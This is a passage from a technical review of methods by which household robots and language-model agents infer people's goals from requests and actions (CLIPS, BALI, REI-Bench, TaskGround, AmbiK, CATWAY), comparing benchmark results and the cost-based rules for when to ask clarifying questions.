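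The literal listener also has two practical handicaps. It stops fetching things once it has carried out its command, so the person has to get the rest herself, while CLIPS keeps helping until she reaches her goal. And a command can include at most four objects, so the literal listener can't bring all six pieces of cutlery in the three-plates problem. CLIPS uses the same limit when interpreting her words but not when acting, so it can still fetch all six. The figure of 1.48 therefore overstates how much time a robot would lose just by taking people literally.

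The words-only version of CLIPS is a fairer comparison because it also ignores what she did before she spoke. Its recall is much higher than the literal listener's (0.96 against 0.70), but its precision is slightly lower (0.59 against 0.64). Reasoning about goals helped it bring more of what she needed but didn't make it more selective. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, since the words-only version still has the list of goals.

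The random-draw version gives better evidence that weighing several goals helps, because it uses the same posterior as full CLIPS and differs only in how it acts. Its plans are shorter than the literal listener's, but its precision and recall are no better. In this test, good inference did little for accuracy when the robot acted on a single randomly drawn goal. An agent that always pursued the most probable goal, as FISER in effect does, would presumably do better than a random draw, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't include one.

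The actions-only version looks weak partly because of when it stops learning. In the main test, the robot's beliefs are frozen once the person has made her request, so that it has the same information as the human judges in the puzzle game. If the robot keeps watching and updating while she works, the actions-only version's precision rises from 0.61 to 0.84, and its plans become only 3% longer than those of standard CLIPS. A robot that can keep watching may therefore gain little from her words except a faster start. (Full CLIPS gains little precision from the extra watching, and its plans become 12% longer on average, because in one problem the robot and the simulated person got stuck waiting on each other.)

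### People and language models in the puzzle game

The puzzle game, Doors, Keys & Gems, takes place on a grid. The person wants one of four gems, most of which are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour. The robot can collect keys or open doors for her. She makes short requests, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 15 of the 30 problems to each of 100 people in the United States. After watching the person's moves and reading her request, participants marked the gems she might want and the keys or doors the robot should deal with. CLIPS's answers correlated with the average human answers at 0.93 for the gems and 0.96 for the keys and doors. The typical participant's correlations with the average were lower, at 0.85 and 0.87. Inference from words alone correlated with people's judgements about the gems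 at 0.74, and inference from actions alone at 0.15.

CLIPS was also more accurate than the human participants. It gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for participants, and its precision in choosing how to help was 0.97, compared with 0.83. Some of this advantage may come from its exact map and planner rather than from better interpretation of the speaker, since participants had to trace routes by eye.

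GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did little better than chance at naming the gem (0.29, where guessing gives 0.25). It had only the final frame of each animation, and it often misread the grid, even referring to keys that weren't there. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes similar trouble in later models, with widespread factual errors in the reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. OpenAI's o3 gave some faulty justifications even when its answers resembled people's.

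Language models do better with a written description of the grid and worked examples. Saad and colleagues adapted 16 of the grids into 20 scenarios for their agent, Tomcat. With seven worked examples, GPT-4o identified the person's aim in 85% of scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 in 80% and Gemma-3-27B in 30%, while the 52 human participants averaged 80%. With a prompt containing two worked problems, the models scored only 50%, 60% and 5%. In many of the failures, the models took the request too literally. For example, when the person said "Can you unlock this red door?" and a blue door also blocked the way, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often treated the red door as the whole task. The examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the longer prompt also told the models to infer which gem the person wanted. GPT-4o's lead over people amounts to about one scenario out of 20.

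### What CLIPS takes for granted

In all 55 problems, the person's true goal was on CLIPS's list. The method calculates a weight for every goal, plan and command, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge becomes impractical as the possibilities multiply. They also worked out by hand which actions people would mention and a formula for the cost of the household tasks.

The simulated person also fits CLIPS's assumption that she plans for both herself and the robot. She carries on alone only if the robot's behaviour becomes ten times more likely to be random than helpful. Real people may never have a plan for the robot, or may ask it for forks just to keep it out of the way. The human judges don't show whether CLIPS would work for such people, because they watched the simulated person rather than being helped themselves.

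Several methods try to avoid the fixed list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), partly by the same researchers, presents a method that generates candidate goals as it runs and weighs them against a person's actions. In GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), described in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes and removes goals after each exchange in a conversation. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the candidate goals change while a person steers a robot arm with a joystick.

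### BALI: goals that nobody listed

BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference) infers a person's goal from both conversation and observed actions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) introduces it for cooking, where the same ingredients can become many dishes. In one example, a person says "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and starts fetching oats and fruit. She could be making fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait.

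The person and the robot take turns. After each of her actions, a language model condenses what she has said and done into one sentence, then proposes a set of possible dishes and scores how well each fits. It adds or drops dishes as the evidence changes. A separate language model scores how relevant each possible next action is to each dish and to each preference she has expressed. BALI adds up the scores:

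S(a) = Σ w_g F_g(a) + Σ w_l F_l(a)

F_g(a) is the relevance of action a to dish g, F_l(a) is its relevance to preference l, and the weights w are adjustable. If fetching fruit scores 0.9 for both oatmeal and parfait, while boiling water scores 0.8 for oatmeal and 0 for parfait, fetching fruit totals 1.8 and boiling water totals 0.8. As with the forks, the robot starts with what both goals need. It looks a few turns ahead, chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total score, carries out the first action and repeats the process.

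These relevance scores resemble CLIPS's expected costs but have a weaker basis, because a language model generates them, while CLIPS computes its costs with a planner that has a model of what each step achieves. Ghose and colleagues list the language model's variability and opacity among the method's limitations.

BALI can also ask. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for the dishes:

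H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

With n dishes, the entropy H is at most log n. BALI asks a question when H / log n, its uncertainty as a share of the maximum, exceeds C, a threshold that reflects how disruptive an interruption would be. C is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. If C were 0.6, BALI would ask about two equally likely dishes, where the share is 1, but not about two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, where it is 0.47. When it asks, it picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. "Do you want something warm or chilled?" would separate oatmeal from parfait.

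This rule can make the robot ask about the dish even when the answer wouldn't change what it does next. If oatmeal and parfait were equally likely and both needed fruit, the robot might ask at once, although it could fetch the fruit first and ask later. CLIPS, by contrast, can identify that the fruit can come first, but it can't ask about the oatmeal at any point.

### Naming the dish and helping to cook it

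Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 recipes, including pasta, stews and smoothies. The simulated person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made one recipe that fitted both. Recipes took 23 steps on average. The simulated person never made mistakes, so any extra steps were caused by the robot.

In the open setting, BALI and the methods compared with it didn't have the list of recipes. The small language model was Phi-4-mini, and the larger one was Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Named correctly" means the percentage of steps at which the robot's best guess was right.

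| Open setting | Extra steps | Named correctly (%) | In its top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 13.09 | 56.4 | 87.3 |
| Larger model only | 11.40 | 45.4 | 74.9 |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8 | 87.3 |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7 | 89.8 |
| BALI, no questions | 4.90 | 57.5 | 98.1 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2 | 98.8 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.12 | 78.9 | 98.9 |

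Naming the goal and helping with it are fairly separate skills. Used alone, the larger model made fewer mistakes than the smaller one (11.40 versus 13.09) but named the dish correctly less often (45.4% versus 56.4%). These models choose actions directly from the person's preferences, without keeping an estimate of her goal, so a model that misnames the dish can still fetch the right ingredient.

BALI without questions shows the same separation more clearly. It names the right dish about as often as the small model alone or GOOD does, yet it makes less than half as many mistakes, so its advantage must come from something other than naming the dish. The true dish is nearly always among its top three, and it favours actions that suit several candidates, which supports the case for weighing goals. But BALI also looks ahead, filters out unsuitable actions and uses the history of the session in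 ways that the other methods don't. Ghose and colleagues didn't remove these features one at a time, so we can't tell from the results how much the weighing contributed.

Asking questions helped BALI modestly. It asked 1.94 questions per session on average, and even with the larger model it saved fewer than two extra steps compared with the version that didn't ask. Whether the questions are worthwhile depends on how much a person minds being interrupted.

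Some of the accuracy figures are inconsistent. Ghose and colleagues report that BALI with questions made its last wrong guess 6 to 7% of the way through a session, on average. If so, it should have been right at more than 90% of steps, but the reported figure is 75 to 79%. The count of extra steps doesn't depend on these guesses and is probably a more reliable measure.

In the closed setting, where the robots had the list of recipes, every method made fewer mistakes than in the open setting. The small model alone made 6.20 mistakes, GOOD 4.98 and BALI without questions 1.92. An actions-only method that had both the recipes and ways of carrying them out made 2.12, fewer than BALI's best result in the open setting. So knowing what people in this kitchen cook helped more than hearing what this person wanted to eat. When BALI had the same kind of knowledge and could ask questions, it made no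 mistakes and asked 1.23 questions per session.

The list had mixed effects on naming the dish. BALI without questions and the larger model alone named it correctly more often with the list, but the small model alone fell from 56% of steps to 54%, and GOOD fell from 57% to 49%. When BALI could ask questions but knew only the names of the recipes, it identified the dish at 64% of steps, compared with 75% in the open setting with the same small model. These drops are puzzling because a list of the right answers shouldn't make them harder to find. One possible explanation is that the scoring was more lenient about free descriptions than about exact recipes.

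### With real people

Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a robot arm with three members of their research group who hadn't worked on the project. The participants used mock ingredients and announced each action so that the robot didn't have to recognise it. One asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in. Another wanted "something healthy", and the robot asked whether to use the pan or the bowl. When the participant chose the bowl, the robot helped make a salad but made one mistake involving oil. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

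None of these trials compared the robot with one that didn't infer goals. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in a building game. A person and a robot assemble coloured pieces into one structure, but each has a picture of it from only one side. For every picture the person might have, a language model predicts what she would do, then compares the prediction with what she did. This comparison replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the language model evaluates actions, which CLIPS leaves to a planner.

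When the researchers removed this inference and kept the planning method, teams needed more steps and people trusted the robot less. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of inference, which the household studies do not do. However, it involved only five participants, all graduate students, and a game in which each player knows the other has a hidden picture.

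## REI-Bench and TaskGround: clarifying the task before planning it

CLIPS and BALI track several possible goals while they act. A simpler approach is to have a language model restate the request as a clear task and then plan from that restatement, without a formal model of how the person chooses her words or actions. FISER similarly separates naming the object from fetching it. Two more recent methods, one for vague references in conversation and one for requests made in a house full of objects, clarify the task before planning using only prompts, with no training.

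### "The heated one"

*REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tests requests that refer to an object without naming it. Each request is part of a conversation of several turns. For example, a person might mention that she has warmed up a potato, talk about lunch for a while, and then tell the robot to put "the heated one" on the table. Phrases like "the heated one", "it" and "that heavy thing" are implicit references, which a listener has to resolve from the conversation or the room, whereas "the potato" would be explicit. Jiang and colleagues think such references matter most for elderly people and children, who use them more often and whom household robots should serve most.

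REI-Bench has nine levels of vagueness, which combine three proportions of implicit references with three kinds of conversation: complete, mixed with irrelevant talk, or with parts left out. The task can stay the same while the wording changes, so if a robot handles "the potato" but fails on "the heated one", the wording must be responsible.

Jiang and colleagues ran six small language models with four planners (procedures that turn a model's output into a sequence of robot actions), including DAG-Plan and HPE. Implicit references lowered the success rate by up to 36.9 percentage points, while irrelevant talk and missing context lowered it less. In most failures, the plan left out the object.

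The May 2025 abstract gave the largest drop as 77.9%, and the published version gives 36.9%. Both figures could describe the same result, since a fall from 47.4% to 10.5% is 36.9 percentage points, or 77.9% of the starting rate. Jiang and colleagues may equally have changed the experiments between versions. Either way, the newer figure is safer to quote.

Leaving out part of the conversation mattered little, which is a little surprising because an implicit reference is useless without the words that explain it. Perhaps the missing parts seldom contained those words, or perhaps the planners made poor use of the conversation even when they had all of it.

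### Rewriting the request

*REI-Bench* proposes a remedy called Task-Oriented Context Cognition (TOCC). Before planning, the model works out what each implicit reference stands for and rewrites the request in a short, clear form, such as "put the potato on the table". It then plans from the rewritten request.

TOCC raised success by 6.5 percentage points on average. Comparing this with the 36.9-point loss doesn't show how much of the loss TOCC recovers, because 36.9 points is the worst case.

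Jiang and colleagues found that TOCC outperformed chain-of-thought prompting, in-context learning (giving the model worked examples) and an "aware prompt" that alerts the model to vague references. They think the aware prompt doesn't make the model reason enough, while the other two methods make the prompt much longer, which handicaps small models running on a robot's own hardware. If they are right about the length, part of TOCC's lead over those two methods comes from its shorter prompt, and that part might disappear with a larger model.

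The rewriting can also do harm. *REI-Bench* includes one model, DeepSeekMath, that did worse with TOCC than without it. DeepSeekMath specialises in mathematics, so it may simply be bad at this kind of rewriting. A rough calculation shows how good the rewriting has to be. Let p be a planner's success rate on clear requests, q its rate on vague ones, and r the share of vague requests that the model rewrites correctly. If every wrong rewriting leads to failure, then

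success with rewriting ≈ r × p

and the extra step pays off only when r is greater than q/p. Suppose a planner succeeds on half of the clear requests. If it manages 20% of the vague ones, the rewriting needs to be right just over 40% of the time. If it already manages 45%, the rewriting needs to be right more than 90% of the time. A clear request has nothing to gain, and any mistake in restating it is a pure loss, much like FISER's losses at Level 1 of HandMeThat.

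None of this involves the person's underlying goal. The model has to connect two parts of a conversation to work out that "the heated one" is the potato, but it doesn't need to know what the potato is for. The tasks were also fairly easy and selected in advance, which helps isolate the effect of vague wording, but the results provide little evidence about tasks that are hard to plan.

### From a whole house to a few conditions

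The requests in *TaskGround* (May 2026) leave out more. In the main example, rain is blowing into a grandmother's home office while she waits for her grandson to call. She mentions the storm and the call and asks, "Can you get my cup and the small table ready in there?" The robot should close the window, wipe the table, wash the dirty cup, and put it on the table, although she hasn't mentioned the window or said that anything needs cleaning.

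The robot receives this request, u, and a complete description of the home, S₀, which lists every room and object with its state and location. The system, also called TaskGround, works in three stages, which its developers name Ground, Infer and Execute:

Ground: R(S₀, u) → Sᵣ

Infer: T(Sᵣ, u) → ĝ, then C(ĝ) → τ̃

Execute: E(τ̃, Sᵣ) → actions

In the Ground stage, a language model reads the request and an inventory of the home, and picks out the objects that might matter. Ordinary code then adds the rooms, containers and surfaces around them. The result, Sᵣ, is a small part of the full scene.

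In the Infer stage, the model turns the slice and the request into ĝ, an ordered list of conditions. For the grandmother these would be CLOSED(window), CLEAN(table), CLEAN(cup) and ON(cup, table). A set of fixed rules, C, then fills gaps in the list. One rule adds cleaning a dirty surface before putting anything on it, and another adds closing an appliance before starting it. The developers call the completed list, τ̃, an executable task structure.

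The Execute stage uses a program, not a language model, to turn each condition into steps such as walking to the sink or opening a cupboard. The program also ensures that whatever the steps require is in place, including a free hand.

*Any House Any Task*, also from 2026, divides the work similarly. Its trained language model translates a request into subgoals in a formal planning language, and a symbolic solver finds the plan.

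### Results by model

TaskGround introduces FullHome, a set of 400 simulated household tasks, to test its system. In 265 of them, only the final state of the home counts. In the other 135, the robot must also do things in the right order, such as cleaning a cup before serving from it. Three hundred of the tasks take place in a single apartment in VirtualHome, the simulator that CLIPS used, and the rest use homes from BEHAVIOR.

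For comparison, each model also planned directly, writing the whole sequence of actions from one prompt that contained the full description of the home. The prompt included an instruction to infer the intended objects and outcomes, so direct planning isn't literal execution. The table gives success rates as percentages, with direct planning before the arrow and TaskGround after it.

| Model | VirtualHome, final state | VirtualHome, order too | BEHAVIOR, final state |
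|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.5 → 73.5 | 26.0 → 46.0 | 46.2 → 64.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 → 57.0 | 4.0 → 34.0 | 32.3 → 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 → 49.0 | 5.0 → 37.0 | 32.3 → 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 → 48.5 | 2.0 → 19.0 | 9.2 → 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5 → 63.0 | 15.0 → 36.0 | 27.7 → 47.7 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 5.0 → 43.5 | 1.0 → 23.0 | 10.8 → 43.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 → 37.0 | 1.0 → 19.0 | 0.0 → 29.2 |
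| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 → 47.5 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 1.5 → 43.1 |

The last two models, with 12 and 9 billion parameters, are small enough to run on local machines. When planning directly, neither solved any of the 200 VirtualHome tasks that depend only on the final state. With TaskGround, Qwen3.5-9B solved 95 of them, about as many as GPT-5 solved directly (91). This result matters for privacy because a family may not want to send a list of everything in its home to an outside company. GPT-5 gained less, 28 points, though that is still a lot for a model that reasons before it answers.

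A success rate of zero is suspicious, though. Even a model that often misinterprets what people want should sometimes complete an easy request, so something else must have been stopping these two models.

In the failures that *TaskGround* describes, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 understood the request well enough but made mistakes in carrying it out. In one task, a person settling on the office couch wants the bread brought over, the small dirty table wiped and the television turned off. GPT-4o wrote "dining_area_id" where the simulator needed a number, which ended the run. GPT-4.1 walked into the right room and tried to pick up the bread, which was inside a closed freezer. In another task, a person going to bed wants the home dark, and both models tried to switch off a ceiling lamp that has no switch. These failures suggest that TaskGround succeeded because it handles object numbers, freezer doors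 and switches in code.

A third case is closer to a failure of inference. Someone about to make a sandwich and "sip some water" at the dining table asks the robot to get the area ready. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wiped the surfaces but left the cup dirty. The TaskGround paper attributes its system's success here to the Infer stage and to a rule that serving water implies a clean cup, so the people who wrote the rules had done some of the inferring in advance. GPT-5 passed all three tasks by planning directly, without TaskGround.

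### Fewer objects, or a better idea of the task?

TaskGround makes the input much shorter, which might by itself improve a model's performance. In VirtualHome, the direct prompt is about 84,300 tokens (words or parts of words), while TaskGround's two prompts total about 4,700.

The developers checked this with a version that trims the scene the same way but has the model write the actions itself. The table shows the percentage of hidden conditions each version met in VirtualHome.

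| | GPT-5, final state | GPT-5, order too | Qwen3.5-9B, final state | Qwen3.5-9B, order too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, direct actions | 77.9 | 49.8 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| Trimmed scene, direct actions | 81.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 | 15.8 |
| TaskGround | 91.2 | 67.2 | 79.3 | 52.5 |

Dropping irrelevant objects from the scene added 4 points to GPT-5's score on tasks that depend on the final state and nothing on tasks where order matters. The rest of TaskGround then added 9 points on the final-state tasks and 18 on the others, so the shorter scene explains little of GPT-5's gain. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 26 points from the shorter scene on the final-state tasks but lost 5 or 6 where order matters, apparently because it wrote longer plans with more mistakes.

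These gains are for single conditions, and a task succeeds only if every condition holds. Each of the three failure cases has between three and six conditions. If every task had three, and GPT-5 met each one independently of the others, the per-condition rates of 77.9% and 91.2% would give task success rates of 47% and 76%, close to the measured 45.5% and 73.5%. A moderate improvement per condition can therefore produce the 28-point jump in the main results.

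TaskGround concludes that inferring the task's structure is a central bottleneck. But the gains beyond those from trimming may not come entirely from inferring what the person wants, because the comparison changes three things at once. The model lists conditions instead of actions, rules add more conditions, and a program carries out the plan, including steps such as opening the freezer. TaskGround still reports large gains without the added rules, but that version kept the program.

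The measure has the same problem. Versions that generate their own actions get credit for a condition only if those actions work. A model that infers the cup should be clean, but tries to wash it before walking over to it, gets no credit for that condition, just like a model that missed it.

A fairer comparison would give the direct planner the same help with execution. If GPT-5 wrote "pick up the bread" and the program opened the freezer for it, the remaining gap would be a much better estimate of how much listing the conditions helps. An easy reverse test would be to give the model the correct conditions, let it write its own actions, and count how often it still fails.

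Trimming the scene also involves inference. The Ground-stage prompt instructs the model to break the request into goals and choose objects for each one. "Set up for work", for instance, should bring in the computer, keyboard and mouse. The model has therefore already guessed what the person wants by the time the scene is trimmed. The trimmed-scene version discards that guess but keeps the objects selected with it, so the second row of the table includes some of the benefit of inference.

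On final-state tasks, GPT-5's slice of the scene contained 96% of the items it needed, plus about two unneeded items for each needed one. Success rose further when the developers supplied a slice based on the true task, but such a slice reveals part of the answer, as Wan and colleagues' object-removal experiment did.

The developers finalized TaskGround's rules before the evaluation, and the system never sees the hidden conditions. Still, the tasks that test order reward robots for preparing a surface before putting things on it and for closing an appliance before starting it, and TaskGround's rules enforce both habits. In a home where people rinse a cup only if it looks dirty, or where the dishwasher door has to stay ajar, the same rules would add unwanted steps.

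FullHome also leaves out strictly ambiguous requests, those with more than one plausible reading. Its human reviewers removed tasks with unclear intent, and the remaining requests were meant to have one answer that the robot could recover from the scene. The grandmother's request omits details, but it can't plausibly mean that she wants the window open. A robot that does well on FullHome has shown that it can fill in missing details, but FullHome doesn't test whether it can choose between two plausible objects, such as a mug and a vase. TaskGround, like FISER, keeps no probabilities that would show such a choice was close.

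### When the person walks away

Sometimes an agent can't yet restate a request correctly, because the person hasn't finished showing what she means. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) tests this situation. A simulated robot first explores a house. Then a person says something like "Bring me a cup. I will be in the bathroom", and starts walking. If the house has two bathrooms, the request is ambiguous until she turns towards one of them a few seconds later.

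The test has two other kinds of task. In the static kind, the object and its destination stay where they were when the robot explored the house. In the other, the person has since moved the object and hints at where it is now, for example by saying that she took the cup with her and is washing her face.

Min and colleagues tested two agents. The stronger one, Reasoner, uses GPT-4o. Every 20 time steps, it receives a text list of the rooms the person might be heading for, which a program makes by extending her recent path a little way and keeping the rooms that lie mostly ahead of her. Reasoner then decides whether it has enough evidence about her destination, and follows her if it doesn't. The other agent, Prompter, uses GPT-3.5 and makes this decision only once, at the start.

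The main score rewards short routes:

score = average of s × L* / max(L, L*)

Here s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L is the length of the agent's route, and L* is the length of the route taken by an agent with a perfect plan. A robot that succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary gets half credit. In unfamiliar houses and with perfect vision, Reasoner scored 81 out of 100 on the static tasks, 52 when objects had moved, and 38 when the person was moving. Prompter scored 56, 32 and 25.

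With a moving person, the plain success rates are the wrong way round. These are percentages from the validation tasks, again with perfect vision.

| | Clear destination | Ambiguous destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 15 | 75 |
| Prompter | 4 | 65 |

The agents did far worse when the person could be going to only one place. They decided they lacked evidence and followed her, when they could have gone straight for the cup. Prompter did this almost every time.

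The scoring exaggerates the effect. Min and colleagues count a clear task as failed if the agent follows the person for more than 50 steps, during which she walks about four metres. Since Reasoner reconsiders every 20 steps, three cautious answers in a row fail the task, even if the robot then delivers the cup. Most people would find being followed that far only slightly annoying. However, the rule does penalize unnecessary checking, which tests of household robots rarely do.

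Reasoner was too cautious when her request was clear, but on the ambiguous tasks it was overconfident about where she was going and often stopped following her too early. Its success rate was 75%, but its route score was only 47, so its successful runs earned about 63% of the available credit on average.

A posterior over rooms would distinguish the two cases before she takes a step. With one bathroom, the probability that she is going there is already close to 1, so following her adds little. With two, each has a probability of about 0.5, and watching her turn a corner could show which one she is heading for. Reasoner has to choose between "enough evidence" and "not enough" without estimating how likely each room is.

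The agent knows the rooms only by number and by what it saw in them, so it has to work out which one is the kitchen. In one prompt that Min and colleagues reprint, the person says she will be washing vegetables. The agent's map shows a fridge in three of the eight rooms, and all three also appear to contain a bed, so following her seems sensible.

### Telling the two explanations apart

In *REI-Bench*, the gain comes from working out what the words refer to, and the person's reasons for wanting the object play no part. Removing irrelevant talk can't explain the whole gain, since such talk did less damage than implicit references. Much of TaskGround's gain for the small models comes from shorter input and a program that handles the details. Shorter input explains little of the gain for GPT-5, and the rest could come from better inference, better execution or both. *Situated Instruction Following*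 makes the strongest case for inferring what the person intends, because the text doesn't include the destination when she speaks. But its agents were bad at inferring it, so the paper shows that agents need this skill, not that adding an inference step would provide it.

Min and colleagues' opening example would make a good test of the difference. Someone asks "Can you bring me a cup?" in two situations with the same cups available. She probably wants the dirty cup from the living room if she is standing at the kitchen sink in rubber gloves, and a clean one if she is at the bathroom sink.

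An experiment could use many such pairs and count a success only when the agent brings the right cup both times. An agent that ignores the person and always fetches the clean cup is right half the time but never succeeds on a pair. One that picks a cup at random succeeds on a quarter of the pairs. A tidier description alone can't raise an agent's success rate above a quarter, provided the tidying keeps both cups and everything the robot knows about the person.

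The same pairs would then go to four versions of an agent, with the full or shortened scene and with or without a step in which the agent states what she is trying to do. All four would need to use the same program to carry out the plan, so that a failure caused by a closed cupboard isn't counted as a misunderstanding. The rule for shortening the scene must not depend on the request. It could, for example, remove a fixed share of the objects other than cups. The versions without the inference step should instead write a description of the room of the same length. If the step raises the number of complete pairs by as much in the short scene as in the long one, the agent is benefiting from a better idea of what she wants. If the gain disappears in the short scene, the step was mostly helping the model search a long list.

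## AmbiK, Ask-to-Act and CATWAY: when to ask instead of guessing

A robot that knows someone wants tea may still find two mugs on the shelf. It can pick one or ask, and the better choice depends on how much a wrong mug would matter and how much the person would mind being asked.

### A mug, a toaster and a plate

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 pairs of kitchen requests to test whether language models can tell when to ask. Each pair contains a clear and an ambiguous version of the same task, along with a list of the objects in the kitchen, about 23 on average. The paper sorts the ambiguous requests by the kind of knowledge needed to resolve them.

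In 42% of the pairs, that knowledge is the person's preference. For example, someone tells the robot to make coffee and pour it into a mug, and the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one. The correct response in AmbiK is to ask, because only the person knows which mug she wants.

Another 42.5% need common sense. A request to toast some bread may not name an appliance, but the robot should use the toaster without asking. The remaining 15.5% concern safety. If the robot has to microwave buffalo wings on an unspecified plate, it can use any microwave-safe one.

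Ivanova and colleagues justify this division with Grice's maxims. People don't say that the vegetables for a salad need washing, because everyone assumes it, and a person who wants them unwashed should say so. The safety requests fit this division less well. A robot that doesn't know whether a plate is microwave-safe should surely ask. Ivanova and colleagues write that an obvious question is more acceptable when safety is at stake, yet their score counts every question about a safety request as a mistake.

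AmbiK also leaves out everything that happened before the request. If someone says "Bring me the ceramic cup" and then "Put the cup on the kitchen table", a listener knows which cup the speaker means. AmbiK always treats the second request as ambiguous when there are several cups. This keeps the test consistent, but it removes the evidence that goal inference relies on. A robot that had observed the earlier events would not need to ask about some of the requests that AmbiK labels as matters of preference.

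### Asking whenever two actions remain

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known earlier rule for when to ask. A language model proposes several possible actions and gives each a probability, and the robot discards those below a cut-off. KnowNo sets the cut-off with a statistical method called conformal prediction, using requests with known answers, so that the right action is kept with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The robot carries out the remaining action if there is only one and asks if there are several.

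Ivanova and colleagues report that the original experiment on a real robot's tasks had a success rate of 87%, with questions on 86% of the tasks. When they repeated it with GPT-3.5, the success rate was 79%, with questions on 85% of the tasks. Only 170 of the dataset's 300 tasks are ambiguous. If the tests had the same mix, the robot must have asked about roughly two thirds of the clear requests too.

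The rule did much worse on AmbiK. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a question, which would ideally be 100 in the preference column and 0 in the others. LofreeCP is a similar method that estimates certainty partly from how often the model repeats an answer.

| | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
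| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

None of these combinations asked noticeably more often when a question was appropriate than when it wasn't. GPT-4 probably got zeros because it put almost all the probability on one action, which left no alternatives to ask about. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at telling when to ask.

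Even a perfectly calibrated version of KnowNo would not account for how serious a mistake is. If a request could refer to either of two mugs, or to either of two cleaning fluids, the robot would ask in both cases because two actions are plausible, even though picking the wrong mug is trivial and picking the wrong cleaning fluid might not be.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from those costs. A request falls under one of four conditions. It is clear if it is feasible and permitted and has only one acceptable reading. It is ambiguous if several readings would lead to different actions, infeasible if the robot lacks something it needs, and unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it. The robot can execute the request, ask about it or refuse it, and each combination has a price:

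| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Derner chose these numbers to express priorities and didn't measure them. Asking about an unsafe request carries a penalty of 2 because a person who insists might persuade the robot to carry it out.

The robot estimates the probability of each condition and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a request is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous. Then:

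cost of executing = 5 × (1 − p)

cost of asking = 1 × p

If a mistake carries a penalty of 5 and an unneeded question a penalty of 1, the robot should act when 5(1 − p) < p, where p is the probability that the request is clear. This means p must be above 5/6, or about 0.83. If the penalty for an unneeded question is 2, the condition is 5(1 − p) < 2p, and the threshold falls to 5/7, or about 0.71. In general, with a penalty of W for a mistake and q for an unneeded question, the robot should act when p is above W / (W + q). The threshold is lower when the person is more easily irritated and higher when a mistake is more serious. When the alternative to "clear" is "unsafe", the same reasoning gives a threshold of 18/19, so a 6% chance of danger is enough to stop the robot from acting.

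These thresholds apply to the probability that the request is clear, which isn't the same as the probability that the robot's best guess is right. "Pass me that from the shelf" fits both a mug and a vase, so its words are ambiguous, but a robot that saw the kettle can still be 89% sure of the mug. Derner also gives a more general rule, which covers this case. A question is worth asking when

cost of the question + expected loss after the answer < expected loss from the best action now

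If the probability that the person wants the mug is 0.89 and the penalty for a mistake is 5, handing over the mug has an expected loss of 0.11 × 5 = 0.55. The penalty for asking a question is 1, so the robot should hand over the mug. If the penalty for a mistake were 20, the expected loss would be 2.2 and the robot should ask. The expected loss after the answer matters too, since "the one on the left" may still be ambiguous when the robot and the person are facing each other.

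Unlike BALI's, this rule gives a question no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

### Mugs that nobody would ask about

Derner took some household requests from AmbiK's preference pairs but left out 55 pairs that involved choosing between interchangeable kitchenware, such as containers that differ only in material or size. Derner judged their ambiguous versions without seeing the intended answers, and would have carried out 45, asked about nine and declined one.

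AmbiK's expected response is a question in all 55 cases, and one of its own examples is the choice between a glass mug and a ceramic one. The pricing rule explains the disagreement. If each mug is equally likely to be the right one, and bringing the wrong one is only half as bad as asking a question, picking at random has an expected loss of 0.25, against 1 for asking. The count of 45 reflects one person's judgement, and someone with a favourite mug would answer differently. Still, it suggests that a robot could do well on AmbiK's preference requests and annoy the people it lives with by asking too many questions.

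Leaving these pairs out also made CATWAY's own test easier in one respect. Its results don't show whether it would ask people about mugs.

### Where the probabilities come from

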